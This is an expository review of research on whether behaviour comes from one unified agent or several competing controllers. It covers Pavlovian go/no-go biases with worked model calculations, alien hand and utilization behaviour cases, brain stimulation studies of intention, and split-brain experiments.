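People have a milder form of the same difficulty. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, tested 47 adults on a task that separates acting from winning, which usually go together. On each trial a person sees one of four abstract pictures, then a circle on one side of the screen, and either presses the key for that side or waits. With two of the pictures she can win £1 or get nothing, and with the other two she can lose £1 or lose nothing. In each pair, pressing is right for one picture and waiting for the other. The right response brings the better outcome on 80% of trials, and the wrong response on 20%. She isn't told which response is right for each picture and has to learn it over 60 trials per picture.

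In a later experiment that reported accuracy for each picture, *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013) gave 90 volunteers a placebo, levodopa (which raises dopamine) or citalopram (which raises serotonin). In *The Role of Pavlovian Bias in Smoking Cessation Success and Neurocognitive Alterations*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested 86 smokers who were trying to quit, using a version of the task with electric shocks in place of lost money.

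| Right response | Placebo group | Levodopa group | Smokers, before treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press to win | 95.5% | 91.7% | 80% |
| Press to avoid a loss or shock | 77.6% | 83.7% | 61% |
| Wait to win | 53.6% | 64.8% | 66% |
| Wait to avoid a loss or shock | 85.6% | 77.3% | 75% |

When the placebo group had to wait to win, they wrongly pressed on 46% of trials, only slightly better than the 50% expected from pressing at random on half the trials. They wrongly pressed on only 14% of trials when waiting avoided a loss. People also pressed too much in general, but that can't explain the pattern, because the prospect of winning increased pressing and the prospect of losing reduced it, whichever response was right. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* reports the same pattern, with errors on 38% of trials that required waiting to win and 11% of trials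 that required pressing to win. *Structural integrity of the substantia nigra and subthalamic nucleus predicts flexibility* (Chowdhury, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2013) also reports it, in 42 adults aged 64 to 75.

Levodopa weakened the bias. Most earlier work had suggested that more dopamine would strengthen it, because dopamine helps to energise actions that lead to reward. Guitart-Masip and colleagues think that the drug mainly changed the balance between controllers, perhaps through the prefrontal cortex.

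In the 2012 experiment, only 26 of the 47 participants learned all four responses well. Among the 30 who did the task in a brain scanner, the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps to stop movements, was more active when a picture required waiting, but only in those who learned. This would fit a supervisor like Norman and Shallice's, which holds back a response that would otherwise occur, though the scans don't show that the activity caused the success.

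### How a cue can outweigh what a person has learned

Guitart-Masip and colleagues describe the behaviour with a model that contains two kinds of learned value. After each trial, the model adjusts the value of the chosen response by prediction error, as in habitual control. It adjusts the value of the picture in the same way, whatever the person did. Leaving out a constant preference for pressing and some random errors, which the full model includes, the person then chooses by softmax between these weights:

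weight of pressing = learned value of pressing + π × value of the picture

weight of waiting = learned value of waiting

The number π sets the strength of the Pavlovian bias. In one example, waiting is the right response to a picture, the learned values are 0.2 for pressing and 0.4 for waiting, and the softmax slope β is 5. Without the bias, the chance of wrongly pressing is 1 / (1 + e^(5 × 0.2)), or 27%. If the picture is worth 0.5 and π is 1, the weight of pressing rises to 0.7 and the chance of wrongly pressing becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.3)), or 82%, even though the learned values of the two responses have not changed.

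The signs reverse for losses. If pressing is worth −0.2, waiting is worth −0.4 and the picture is worth −0.5, the bias lowers the weight of pressing to −0.7, and the chance of correctly pressing falls from 73% to 18%.

Success can even strengthen the bias. If a person always waited when she saw this picture, she would win on 80% of trials. Counting a win as 1, the values of waiting and of the picture would both approach 0.8, while pressing would be worth 0.2. With π at 1, the picture's full value would be added to pressing, giving it 1.0 against 0.8 for waiting, so she would start to press again. Each mistake lowers her winnings and so the value of the picture, which reduces the bias. With the same slope, the model's rate of wrong presses settles at about 43%, however long she practises.

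The 2012 experiment compared six models, and this one explained the choices best after a penalty for complexity. It fit better than a model with only a constant preference for pressing, and better than one that weighted wins and losses differently.

### A bias in choosing or in learning

The same errors could arise while people learn, before any conflict at the moment of choice. Someone might learn quickly from wins that follow a press but slowly from wins that follow waiting. If a win raised her value for pressing from 0 to 0.3 but her value for waiting only from 0 to 0.1, she would come to overrate pressing. Her errors would then come from a single set of distorted values, with no second controller overriding them. Dorfman and Gershman cite a 2017 study by Swart and colleagues in which a learning bias of this kind explained at least part of the effect.

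*Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared the two explanations in 56 people. Half saw the result of each choice after half a second and half after 6.5 seconds. The bias was robust in both groups, although Vahedi and colleagues had expected the delay to weaken it, because learning from delayed results relies more on the brain's system for deliberate, conscious learning. A bias in choosing explained it better than a bias in learning, the opposite of what they had expected. Scalp recordings of electrical activity also gave no evidence that the brain processed results differently after pressing and after waiting.

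These results suggest that something overrides accurate learning. They don't show that the override comes from a separate controller, because a single learner with a fixed preference for acting when there is something to gain could produce the same results.

### Whether practice removes the bias

Ereira and colleagues trained people for three days in each of five experiments. In the first, 42 people did the key-pressing task with new pictures each day. They got better overall and lost some of their general tendency to press, but the Pavlovian bias did not change. The data were about nine times more likely if training had no effect on the bias than if it had one.

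The bias disappeared in only one experiment. Its 26 participants played a sheepdog and chose between the words "chase" and "ignore" for each cartoon sheep. Both choices required a key press, so neither involved keeping still, yet the bias was strong on the first day. By the third day there was no sign of it, but average accuracy had not improved, because people got better where the bias had hurt them and worse where it had helped.

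When these people then did the original pressing task, they showed no significant bias there either, but the evidence that the bias had gone was weak. The successful version also differed from the pressing task in several ways, including its story, wording and how it mixed the sheep together. Versions with only some of these features did not remove the bias. Ereira and colleagues therefore conclude that choosing between words is necessary but not sufficient to remove the bias.

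The bias affects words, which is a problem for the simple view that Pavlovian reactions are built-in movements. Either those reactions can extend to the meaning of a response, or people come to the task with a more general expectation that active options are the right way to get rewards.

### A sensible default

Dorfman and Gershman argue that the Pavlovian bias follows from a reasonable way of dealing with uncertainty. In their account, the brain predicts reward in two ways. The Pavlovian predictor uses only the cue, while the instrumental predictor uses both the cue and the action. If actions make no difference, the instrumental predictor has to estimate more values from the same data, so chance results distort its estimates more. After ten trials, the value of a cue is estimated from ten results, but the value of each action from perhaps five. The Pavlovian predictor therefore works better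 when people have little control or little experience.

Their model weights each predictor by how well it has predicted so far. Say the weights start equal. The Pavlovian predictor, which uses only the cue, gives reward a probability of 0.5, and the other predictor, which also takes pressing into account, gives it 0.8 if the person presses. If she presses and gets the reward, the odds in favour of the Pavlovian predictor are multiplied by 0.5/0.8, and its weight falls from 50% to 38%. If she presses and gets nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.5/0.2, and its weight rises to 71%.

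Two experiments tested this by having people learn when to press for small bonuses, with no punishments. One picture rewarded pressing 75% of the time and another rewarded waiting 75% of the time. A third varied how much control people had. In the low-control condition, it paid off half the time whether or not they pressed, while in the high-control condition, pressing paid off 80% of the time. The bias was measured as accuracy on the first picture minus accuracy on the second. It was slightly larger under low control, both when 185 people each did one condition (*d* = 0.31) and when 129 people did both (*d* = 0.18). The bias also shrank over the course of each experiment, as the theory predicts, since more data favour the instrumental predictor. A general habit of pressing would instead have made the bias larger under high control, where pressing earned more.

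One weakness is that Dorfman and Gershman excluded about 30% of each sample for inaccuracy. They dropped anyone who was correct less than 30% of the time on any one picture, which would include people who almost always pressed when they should have waited.

Later evidence is mixed. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, found that a slow rhythm of electrical activity over the frontal cortex tracked how much control people could infer they had. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* reports that low control changed the bias in the expected direction when the researchers estimated it with a model, but not on a simple measure of behaviour. The theory also needs a definition of control. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*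 tracks how uncertain outcomes are and leaves separating control from predictability to future work. People can predict some events exactly without being able to influence them, such as sunrise.

The theory has been worked out less fully for harm. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* simulates two cues that lead to equally frequent shocks if the animal acts as well as it can. With one cue, no action is better than another, while with the other, pulling a chain is the only way to avoid some of the shocks. Pavlovian reactions are stronger with the first cue, as in Dorfman and Gershman's theory.

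### Cues that change unrelated actions

Psychologists also study the conflict by training the two controllers separately, in a procedure called *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*. An animal or person first learns that a cue predicts a reward, then separately learns to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then stops the rewards and presents the cue while the lever is available. Cues for reward typically make pressing more vigorous and cues for punishment weaken it, even though the cues were never paired with the lever during training.

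This could help explain relapse in addiction, but the evidence is inconsistent. Lee and colleagues describe some studies in which transfer was stronger in people with alcohol dependence and others that found no difference. They suggest that the bias matters only in people who are trying to stop, because only they have a goal it can defeat. Among the smokers they studied, the strength of the bias did not by itself predict who quit. Attending the clinic did, but the link was weaker in smokers with a strong bias. The finding is preliminary, and attendance is only a rough measure of how much people wanted to quit.

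Payzan-LeNestour and Doran extend the idea to gambling. They consider a bet with an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $40, which loses $6.40 on average. In their model, someone who knows these odds and dislikes risk would always refuse it. But if she sees it pay out several times in a row, her craving for it grows, and after six wins she takes it about a quarter of the time. If she simply liked risk, her choices would have shown it from the start. Participants in their experiment behaved like the model. Payzan-LeNestour and Doran expect this bias to weaken with practice, unlike a habit, which familiar surroundings trigger more reliably the more often someone has acted on it.

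The timing of a reward may also matter. In *Pavlovian impatience*, Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024) identified a sum available today that each of 184 people valued as much as €28 in 120 days. They then used the two rewards in a task that required pressing for some cues and waiting for others, and report that anticipating the immediate reward increased approach. If responses depended only on a single scale of value, the two rewards should have had the same effect. However, an earlier transfer experiment by the same group found no effect of delay.

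### Two controllers or one learner

On the patchwork reading, a person in these tasks has two controllers. One has learned which response works, and the other reacts to what the cue predicts, whether or not its reaction works. On the unified reading, she has one learner that starts out expecting that acting brings rewards and keeping still avoids harm. This initial expectation, called a *prior*, is usually right, but a learner with little evidence will get the exceptions wrong, such as when a hunter has to keep still to catch an animal or a pedestrian has to run from a car.

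The pigeons' behaviour favours the patchwork reading, since a reasonable prior should weaken after repeated losses of grain. Three days of training also failed to reduce the bias in most versions of Ereira and colleagues' task, which favours the same reading. But they used new cues each day, and a learner may be right to start with the same prior for each unfamiliar cue. In Dorfman and Gershman's experiments the bias faded, as the unified reading predicts.

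The timing of the bias does little to show whether it is a prior or a reaction to a cue's value. Among the older adults in Chowdhury and colleagues' study, the tendency to press for rewards was present in the first ten trials, whereas the tendency to wait when facing losses emerged later. A prior should be strongest at the start, and a reaction to value needs time to build up. But a learner can't apply a prior about losses until it has found out which pictures bring them, so the later tendency could be either.

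The original model comparison doesn't settle the matter either. Guitart-Masip and colleagues tested a prior that experience could erase, and it fitted worse than a constant preference for pressing. However, that prior favoured pressing for every picture. The unified reading needs a prior that favours pressing for possible wins and waiting for possible losses, which they did not test.

Dorfman and Gershman's theory lies between the two views. It has two controllers, but a single process weighs them by how well each predicts reward. If the theory is right, the brain is divided in how it selects actions but is still organised around one goal.

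An experiment could distinguish between the readings by changing the value of a cue without teaching anything about the responses to it. Guitart-Masip and colleagues suggest including trials with outcomes but no choices. People would first press and wait equally often for a picture for which waiting is rewarded, until they had plenty of evidence about both responses. Then one group would see the picture followed by free wins, and another would see it followed by nothing, with neither able to respond. Finally, both groups would choose again.

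Two controllers would make the groups differ. In the earlier example, free wins that raised the picture's value from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise wrong presses from 82% to 95%, and blank outcomes that lowered it to 0.1 would reduce them to 38%. A single learner with ample evidence about both responses should press equally often in either group, because neither group has learned anything new about pressing. Both groups would have had the same lack of control, so that could not explain a difference between them. If they did differ, repeating the test after several hundred more choices would show whether the difference fades, as Dorfman and Gershman's theory predicts, or persists, as it would with a constant π.

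## Hands that act without the person's intention

Someone who presses a key by mistake still knows that she pressed it, but after certain kinds of brain damage, people can lose that certainty about one hand. The hand reaches, grasps or pulls at their clothes while they try to stop it, and they describe it as having a will of its own. Neurologists call this *alien hand syndrome* or *anarchic hand syndrome*. It looks like strong evidence for the patchwork view, because the hand seems to act purposefully against the person's wishes.

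The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala describes a patient, Mrs GP, in The Psychologist. At a family dinner, her left hand picked up leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth, to her dismay. A little later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her again, it grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. Her right hand intervened, and the ice cream fell in the struggle.

Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of White Matter Disconnection*, followed a 71-year-old woman, BG, for six months after a stroke. Her left hand sometimes failed to move when she wanted it to, drifted about in the air, and interfered with her right hand when she was dressing or washing. Weakness can't explain this, because her arm regained its strength within weeks, though she never regained normal feeling in the hand. At first, the sight of an object near the hand could make it grope. That had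 stopped by three months, but the grasping, the drifting and the conflict between her hands continued, less often than before.

### Control and ownership

The early literature did not distinguish losing control of a hand from losing the sense that it is one's own. According to Mark (2025), in *Alien Hand*, the neurologists Brion and Jedynak introduced the name "foreign hand" in 1972 for two kinds of patient. Some did not recognise their own hand when they held it in the other hand, out of sight. Another watched his left hand write gibberish and felt as if somebody else had written it. Most patients who can't control a hand still know that it is theirs, and in 1991 Della Sala and colleagues proposed the name "anarchic hand" for these patients. The older name is still more common for loss of control.

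A person can also lose the sense of having made a movement they intended. In *Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage*, Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues found that a patient had an abnormal sense of agency even when moving the affected hand on purpose. A patient's report that something else is moving the hand is therefore good evidence of how the movement feels, but weaker evidence that a second agent is producing it.

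### Three forms

Researchers usually distinguish three forms by the site of the damage. Mark's review gives these typical behaviours and examples:

| Form | Usual damage | Typical behaviour | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontal | Inner surface of the frontal lobe, opposite the affected hand | Grasps objects within reach and has trouble letting go | Reached for a burning napkin until the other hand held it back |
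| Callosal | The corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, or the cortex beside it | Undoes what the other hand is doing, or does something unrelated | Unzipped a man's jacket while he shaved with the other hand |
| Posterior | Areas towards the back of the brain, with loss of feeling in the arm | Drifts upwards, or strikes and pinches the patient's own body | Knocked off a woman's glasses |

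These forms overlap. BG's stroke damaged the back of her right hemisphere, and her drifting hand fits the posterior form. But her groping, her grasping and the conflict between her hands are more common after damage farther forward. Pacella and colleagues traced the nerve fibres that the stroke had interrupted and concluded that some of her symptoms came from regions that were intact but disconnected from the areas they normally work with.

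### Using whatever is in reach

In 1983 the French neurologist Lhermitte was the first to describe a related disorder, utilization behaviour. He put an everyday object, such as a glass, within reach of the patient's hands and watched. A healthy person would ask what to do with it, but his patients simply used it. Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) point out in *Utilization Behavior* that these patients notice no mismatch between what they do and what they intend, and claim that they wanted to do it.

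However, a patient might reasonably assume that a doctor who offers her a glass wants her to drink. Tim Shallice and colleagues tested this by putting objects on the desk, but not directly in front of the patient, while she was occupied with another task. If she used the objects anyway, she was unlikely to be responding to an implied request. They did observe this behaviour, and called it *incidental* utilization behaviour to distinguish it from the *induced* kind that Lhermitte's method produces. They also graded what patients did, from toying with an object to carrying out a coherent activity with it.

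Later results suggest that the check was needed. Besnard and colleagues tested 60 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and found no incidental cases. Among the 30 with frontal damage, three used objects the examiner offered them, and twelve used objects that suddenly appeared while they were describing an everyday activity. But in one study of people with a form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly changes behaviour, 66% showed the incidental kind. So politeness may explain some of the behaviour that Lhermitte's method elicits, but not all of it.

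The two disorders pose a problem for the view that an action belongs to a person if she endorses it. Mrs GP disowned what her hand did, but a patient with utilization behaviour accepts a similar movement as his own, even though the sight of the object seems to have triggered it. His approval may come after the act and not help cause it. If so, when people do what they say they want, that is poor evidence that their goals control their actions.

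### A restraint that fails

Goldberg's explanation of the frontal form, the main one, divides the brain areas that prepare movements into two systems. The medial system lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere and includes the supplementary motor area and the anterior cingulate cortex. It starts actions that come from the person's own plans. The lateral system, in the premotor cortex on the outer surface, prepares actions in response to what is in front of the person. Normally the medial system restrains the lateral one.

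When a person sees a cup, her lateral system prepares to reach for it, and if she has no use for the cup, her medial system stops the reach. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, so damage to the medial system in one hemisphere removes this restraint from the opposite hand. That hand then responds to cups, napkins and door handles while the other still follows her plans. Shallice and colleagues similarly explained utilization behaviour as a failure of the supervisory system.

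The case of a stroke patient known as C.U. connects the two disorders. C.U. had damage to the supplementary motor area on both sides and showed utilization behaviour, which the researchers described as a "double anarchic hand". Perhaps people notice that one hand is acting against their will only when they still control the other. But Mark also cites a patient who had alien movements in both hands after his medial frontal cortex was destroyed on both sides. He was embarrassed by actions he had not willed, so losing restraint on both sides does not always stop a person from objecting.

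Evidence from groups of patients gives the medial account some support. *Alien limb syndrome* reports that among people with corticobasal syndrome, a degenerative brain disorder that often causes alien limb, changes in an area just in front of the supplementary motor area were associated with the presence and severity of the unwanted movements. The account fits a hand that seizes a cup better than one that attacks its owner, because some patients' hands slap or choke them during sleep, when nothing they see could trigger the movement.

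### Lost communication between the hemispheres

The usual explanation for the callosal form is that the hemispheres can no longer coordinate. In most people the left hemisphere leads in language and skilled movement. It directs the right hand through its own motor areas, but depends largely on the corpus callosum to influence the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. If the corpus callosum is damaged, the right hemisphere can move the left hand without the left hemisphere's influence.

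*Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* describes a woman, MS, in whom a burst aneurysm had damaged the middle of the corpus callosum. In the following months, when she tried to open her wardrobe with one hand, the other hand would shut it. Such conflicts can extend beyond the hands. Mark mentions a patient from 1944 who, when trying to buy bread, repeatedly picked it up and put it down again, and others who complained that they could not decide between two opposite actions.

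On one reading, each hemisphere plans and acts for itself, so that one aims to open the wardrobe and the other to close it. The brain would then be two agents rather than a patchwork of policies. Mark doubts that the right hemisphere is considering what the patient needs, and suggests that it reacts impulsively to movements that the left hemisphere starts. In several cases the left hand began an action that the examiner had requested of the right hand, before the right hand could respond, which looks more like a triggered reaction than a rival plan. An open wardrobe door is also a familiar cue for closing it, so the visual triggers that Goldberg describes could explain some of the conflicts between hands too.

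Damage to the callosum is evidently not enough by itself to cause an alien hand. Of 157 patients who had callosal strokes at one hospital over eleven years, only five had an alien hand. Such strokes often spare part of the callosum, but even in a series of 15 patients whose callosum was surgically divided to control epilepsy, only three had a lasting alien hand. All three were left-handed and had some language ability in both hemispheres.

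### Unwanted and willed movements in one scanner

Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, scanned one patient, WH, a 75-year-old man with possible corticobasal degeneration. His left hand would grab his face, and when he tried to free himself with his right hand, the grip tightened and he got scratched. He had started covering the arm at night and sleeping with the lamp on.

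The researchers needed a way to produce unwanted movements on demand. They found that if someone nudged WH's left hand away from his body, it immediately pushed back, which his right hand never did. During the scan, an experimenter nudged one hand or the other every two seconds, in eight 16-second periods for each hand. In a second experiment, WH bent and straightened each hand on purpose. He could do this with his left hand, but said it took great effort and concentration.

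Unwanted and willed movements of the same hand both came with activity in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, and in the precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Only the unwanted movements also activated the right inferior frontal gyrus, which helps to stop movements. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that this activity reflects WH's attempts to hold the hand back. If so, his brain was producing the movement and trying to suppress it at the same time.

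The supplementary motor area appeared in the results for willed movements but not for unwanted ones, as Goldberg's account predicts. But one experiment compared nudges to the left hand with nudges to the right, while the other compared movement with rest. Pushing back against a nudge is also much simpler than grabbing a face. The researchers acknowledge that the touch could have caused some of the activity, though the same touch to the right hand did not produce it.

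The precuneus result has better support. WH's precuneus was active when his alien hand moved, whether or not he intended it, but not when he moved his healthy hand. Schaefer and colleagues link this to conflict over who was in control. In a later study described by Mark, 16 people with corticobasal syndrome and an alien hand had shrinkage in areas connected to the precuneus, while 25 people with the syndrome but no alien hand did not.

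### Wanting to move without moving

Brain surgery on conscious patients has let researchers separate the wish to move from the movement more directly. Before removing a tumour, surgeons often stimulate the brain electrically to find the areas they must avoid. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) reports on seven patients studied during this procedure.

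When surgeons stimulated the lower part of the right parietal lobe, patients felt a strong desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side. On the left, they felt an intention to move their lips or talk. At higher currents, they believed they had made these movements, although muscle recordings showed no activity. One man said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" (Yong, 2009, *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*). When surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied it. One bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and, when asked, said he had felt nothing.

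In 1991 Itzhak Fried found that stimulating the supplementary motor area produced an urge to move that patients felt as irresistible and not as their own will. Desmurget's patients, by contrast, spontaneously spoke of "will", "desire" and "wanting to". A brain can therefore produce a wish to move without the movement, or the reverse, and it can also produce an urge that the person disowns. If these come from partly separate processes, an alien hand is easier to understand, because the hand could move while the processes that normally produce a feeling of intention are inactive.

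However, *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* counts only four patients who had the parietal stimulation, one of whom had a tumour near the site that might have reorganised the surrounding cortex. Researchers also dispute where awareness of movement arises. In a later experiment, *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients moved a hand while surgeons stimulated either the premotor cortex or an area that registers touch. Stimulating either area interrupted the movement, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that they had stopped. This result points to a larger role for the premotor cortex in awareness than Desmurget's emphasis on the parietal lobe would suggest.

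### How much this supports a patchwork

These cases show that fairly organised behaviour can run without the person's approval, and even while she tries to stop it. Taking a fish bone from a plate and putting it in the mouth requires finding it, shaping the fingers to it and steering the arm. The unified-agent view has to allow for controllers that can do all of this on their own when the rest of the brain can no longer restrain them.

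It is much less clear that these controllers have goals and not just policies. Mrs GP's hand put fish bones in her mouth, which wouldn't satisfy hunger or serve any other obvious purpose. That is roughly what we would expect if the sight of something on a plate triggered an eating routine. In that respect the hand resembles Brooks's can-collecting robot, Herbert. WH's tightening grip might look like determination, but it also resembles the way his hand pushed back when an experimenter nudged it.

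The patients themselves adapt much more clearly than their hands do. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of people who put the hand under a blanket or a wheelchair table, wedged it between their legs, or asked for the arm to be tied to the bed. They used whatever means were available to restrain it. Reports of what the hands do show no obvious equivalent, although clinicians have rarely looked for one. An examiner could place a cup in a box with an unfamiliar catch and see whether a hand that seizes cups ever works out how to open the box while the patient is attending to something else.

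Some cases are harder for this reading to explain. Some patients' hands have fought each other for the steering wheel of a moving car, and a hand that keeps countering the other as the other's movements change seems to be adjusting to something. But a policy of opposing the other hand's movements would have the same result, without any goal for where the car should go.

Most of the evidence comes from single patients, and striking cases are more likely to be written up. The hand also moves as intended much of the time, and nobody has explained why the unintended movements come and go. Some patients recover within days, before anyone can test them thoroughly, and many reports do not record whether the patient felt that something else was in control. Even counting cases is difficult. Moghib and colleagues' table of 72 cases appears to list the same 77-year-old woman twice, once with the posterior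 form and once with the frontal form.

It is also uncertain whether an alien hand reveals anything that was there before the injury. The usual interpretation is that damage releases a controller that the healthy brain keeps in check. But the condition generally appears days or weeks after a sudden injury, and Mark takes this to suggest that it results from the brain reorganising itself as it recovers. He adds that it is rare in children and almost unknown in people born without a corpus callosum. In a few patients it has begun within minutes or hours of a stroke, which fits the usual interpretation better. If reorganisation is the usual cause, the unwanted movements may be partly a product of the damaged brain, and they would be weaker evidence of how many controllers a healthy person has.

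## Whether a divided brain holds one agent or two

An alien hand seems too simple to be a second agent, but a whole hemisphere might be one. In severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum so that seizures can't spread from one hemisphere to the other. The first patients, in the 1940s, seemed so little changed that Roger Sperry, a neuroscientist at Caltech, wondered what the callosum did. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that he began with cats and monkeys. He cut both the callosum and the crossing between the optic nerves, so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. After an animal learned a task with one eye covered, he covered the other eye instead, and the animal generally had to learn the task again.

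Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga then tested human patients, whose optic nerves were intact. Signals from each half of the visual field go to the opposite hemisphere, whichever eye is looking. If a patient stares at a dot and a picture appears to the left of it, too briefly for her eyes to move, only her right hemisphere receives the picture directly. Touch signals from each hand also go mainly to the opposite hemisphere.

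In an interview in *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), Michael Miller, a former student of Gazzaniga's, gives the example of a split-brain patient whose eyes are closed. She can name a comb in her right hand but not in her left, because her speech depends on the left hemisphere. If someone tells her to use what is in her left hand, she runs the comb through her hair.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes more striking cases. A patient called Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain the drawing. In another test, he saw a digit on his left and guessed aloud what it was while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower", until he said the right number. This looks like two agents playing a game, but perhaps a single agent knew the digit, had trouble saying it, and used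 the game to find the word.

### The chicken and the shovel

In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. They then laid out cards that both hemispheres could see and asked him to point to the ones that matched. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. Both choices made sense, since a shovel is used to clear snow.

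The experimenters asked the patient why he had chosen the shovel. His left hemisphere, which produced his speech, had information about the claw, the cards and the pointing hand, but none about the snow. In Gazzaniga's account, reproduced by The Planetary Society, he didn't say that he didn't know. He answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* adds that he answered immediately.

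Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an *interpreter*, a process that explains the person's behaviour using whatever information it has. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Splitting the Brain*, he later came to think that a normal brain has thousands of modules, which produce thoughts and emotions, and one interpreter for all of them. This is a patchwork view that also explains why people feel like one self. The interpreter works roughly like an observer taking Dennett's intentional stance, except that it attributes beliefs and desires to the person it belongs to.

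A more recent patient, TJ, behaved in a similar way. She had to copy patterns with coloured blocks, a task the right hemisphere usually does better. When she struggled to do it with her right hand, she said something was wrong with her eyesight. She then made most of the patterns quickly with her left hand.

Healthy people also invent explanations. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. This fits the interpreter hypothesis, though it doesn't show that one process in the left hemisphere is responsible. Such mistakes also don't show that people's explanations are usually wrong. Gazzaniga's patient guessed badly because surgery had cut off the relevant information, and far more of it would be available in an intact brain.

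Another of Gazzaniga's examples is harder to reconcile with two fully isolated hemispheres. According to Discover's *The Last of the Split Brain Patients*, he showed the word "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. The drawing combined both words, so either the right hemisphere influenced the right hand or some information about the smile reached the left hemisphere.

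### Pinto's challenge

Yair Pinto and colleagues argued in *Split brain* (2017) that the textbook account is wrong about patients' responses. They tested two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. According to *The Psychologist*, the patients said or pointed to where a picture was, identified it, or compared pictures on opposite sides of the screen.

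As textbooks predict, the split-brain patients couldn't compare items across the two visual fields. But they recognised the location, orientation and identity of single items in either field far better than chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This was also true when they were highly confident, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that cutting the corpus callosum divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

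De Haan and colleagues describe a test in which a patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and matched words to pictures better when they appeared on the right. His performance depended on the side of the screen but not on how he answered. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what was there.

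### Other ways for information to cross

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, reply that two conscious hemispheres could produce the same results. They suggest three routes:

- *Cross-cueing*: one hemisphere makes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect.
- *Remaining pathways*: connections below the cortex carry rough information about where things are.
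- *Same-side control*: each hemisphere can direct simple pointing with the hand on its own side.

The best evidence for cross-cueing comes from a patient called LB, who could say which number from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left. He took steadily longer for larger numbers, and he explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". His left hemisphere was apparently counting until some signal from the right hemisphere stopped it.

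A hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side can also make two responses look like one idea. When a patient called JW saw "bow" and "arrow" on opposite sides of his visual field, he drew a bow and arrow with his left hand. When he saw "hot" and "dog", he used the same hand to draw a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never drew the food.

Pinto's group answered that cross-cueing should take time, but their patients pointed about as fast when one hemisphere saw the target and the other controlled the hand as when the same hemisphere did both. Volz and colleagues think that years of practice could have made the cues very fast, and note that the 2017 study did not report response times for the spoken answers, which would have been the best place to look for a delay. The two sides also disagree about the data. Volz and colleagues say that in the first experiment the patient could report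 a target's location from the "wrong" side but not its identity, as one would expect from cross-cueing.

Volz and colleagues also cite tests in which split-brain patients could remember two separate sequences of patterns, one on each side, while healthy controls could not. Patients also found a target about twice as fast when half of the display appeared on each side, but controls gained nothing from dividing it. These results show that the two hemispheres can work in parallel. They are weaker evidence that both are conscious, since, as de Haan and colleagues note, healthy brains also run many unconscious processes in parallel.

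A later study of DDC, *Visual integration across fixation*, found that he was very poor at matching two items across the midline but very confident in his answers. He could combine the two sides when the task forced him to work slowly, one step at a time, which the study attributes to a slow, conscious form of integration. But a slow task also gives the hemispheres more time to cue each other, so the result is consistent with either one agent or two.

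### One centimetre of callosum

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four new patients. Surgeons had cut the whole callosum in three. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon stopped about a centimetre short because an artery was becoming congested, which left part of the *splenium*, the rear end of the callosum, intact. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger and the patient showed where with either the same hand or the other one. In another, the patient named objects by touch.

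| Patient | Callosum | Touch located with the same hand | Touch located with the other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

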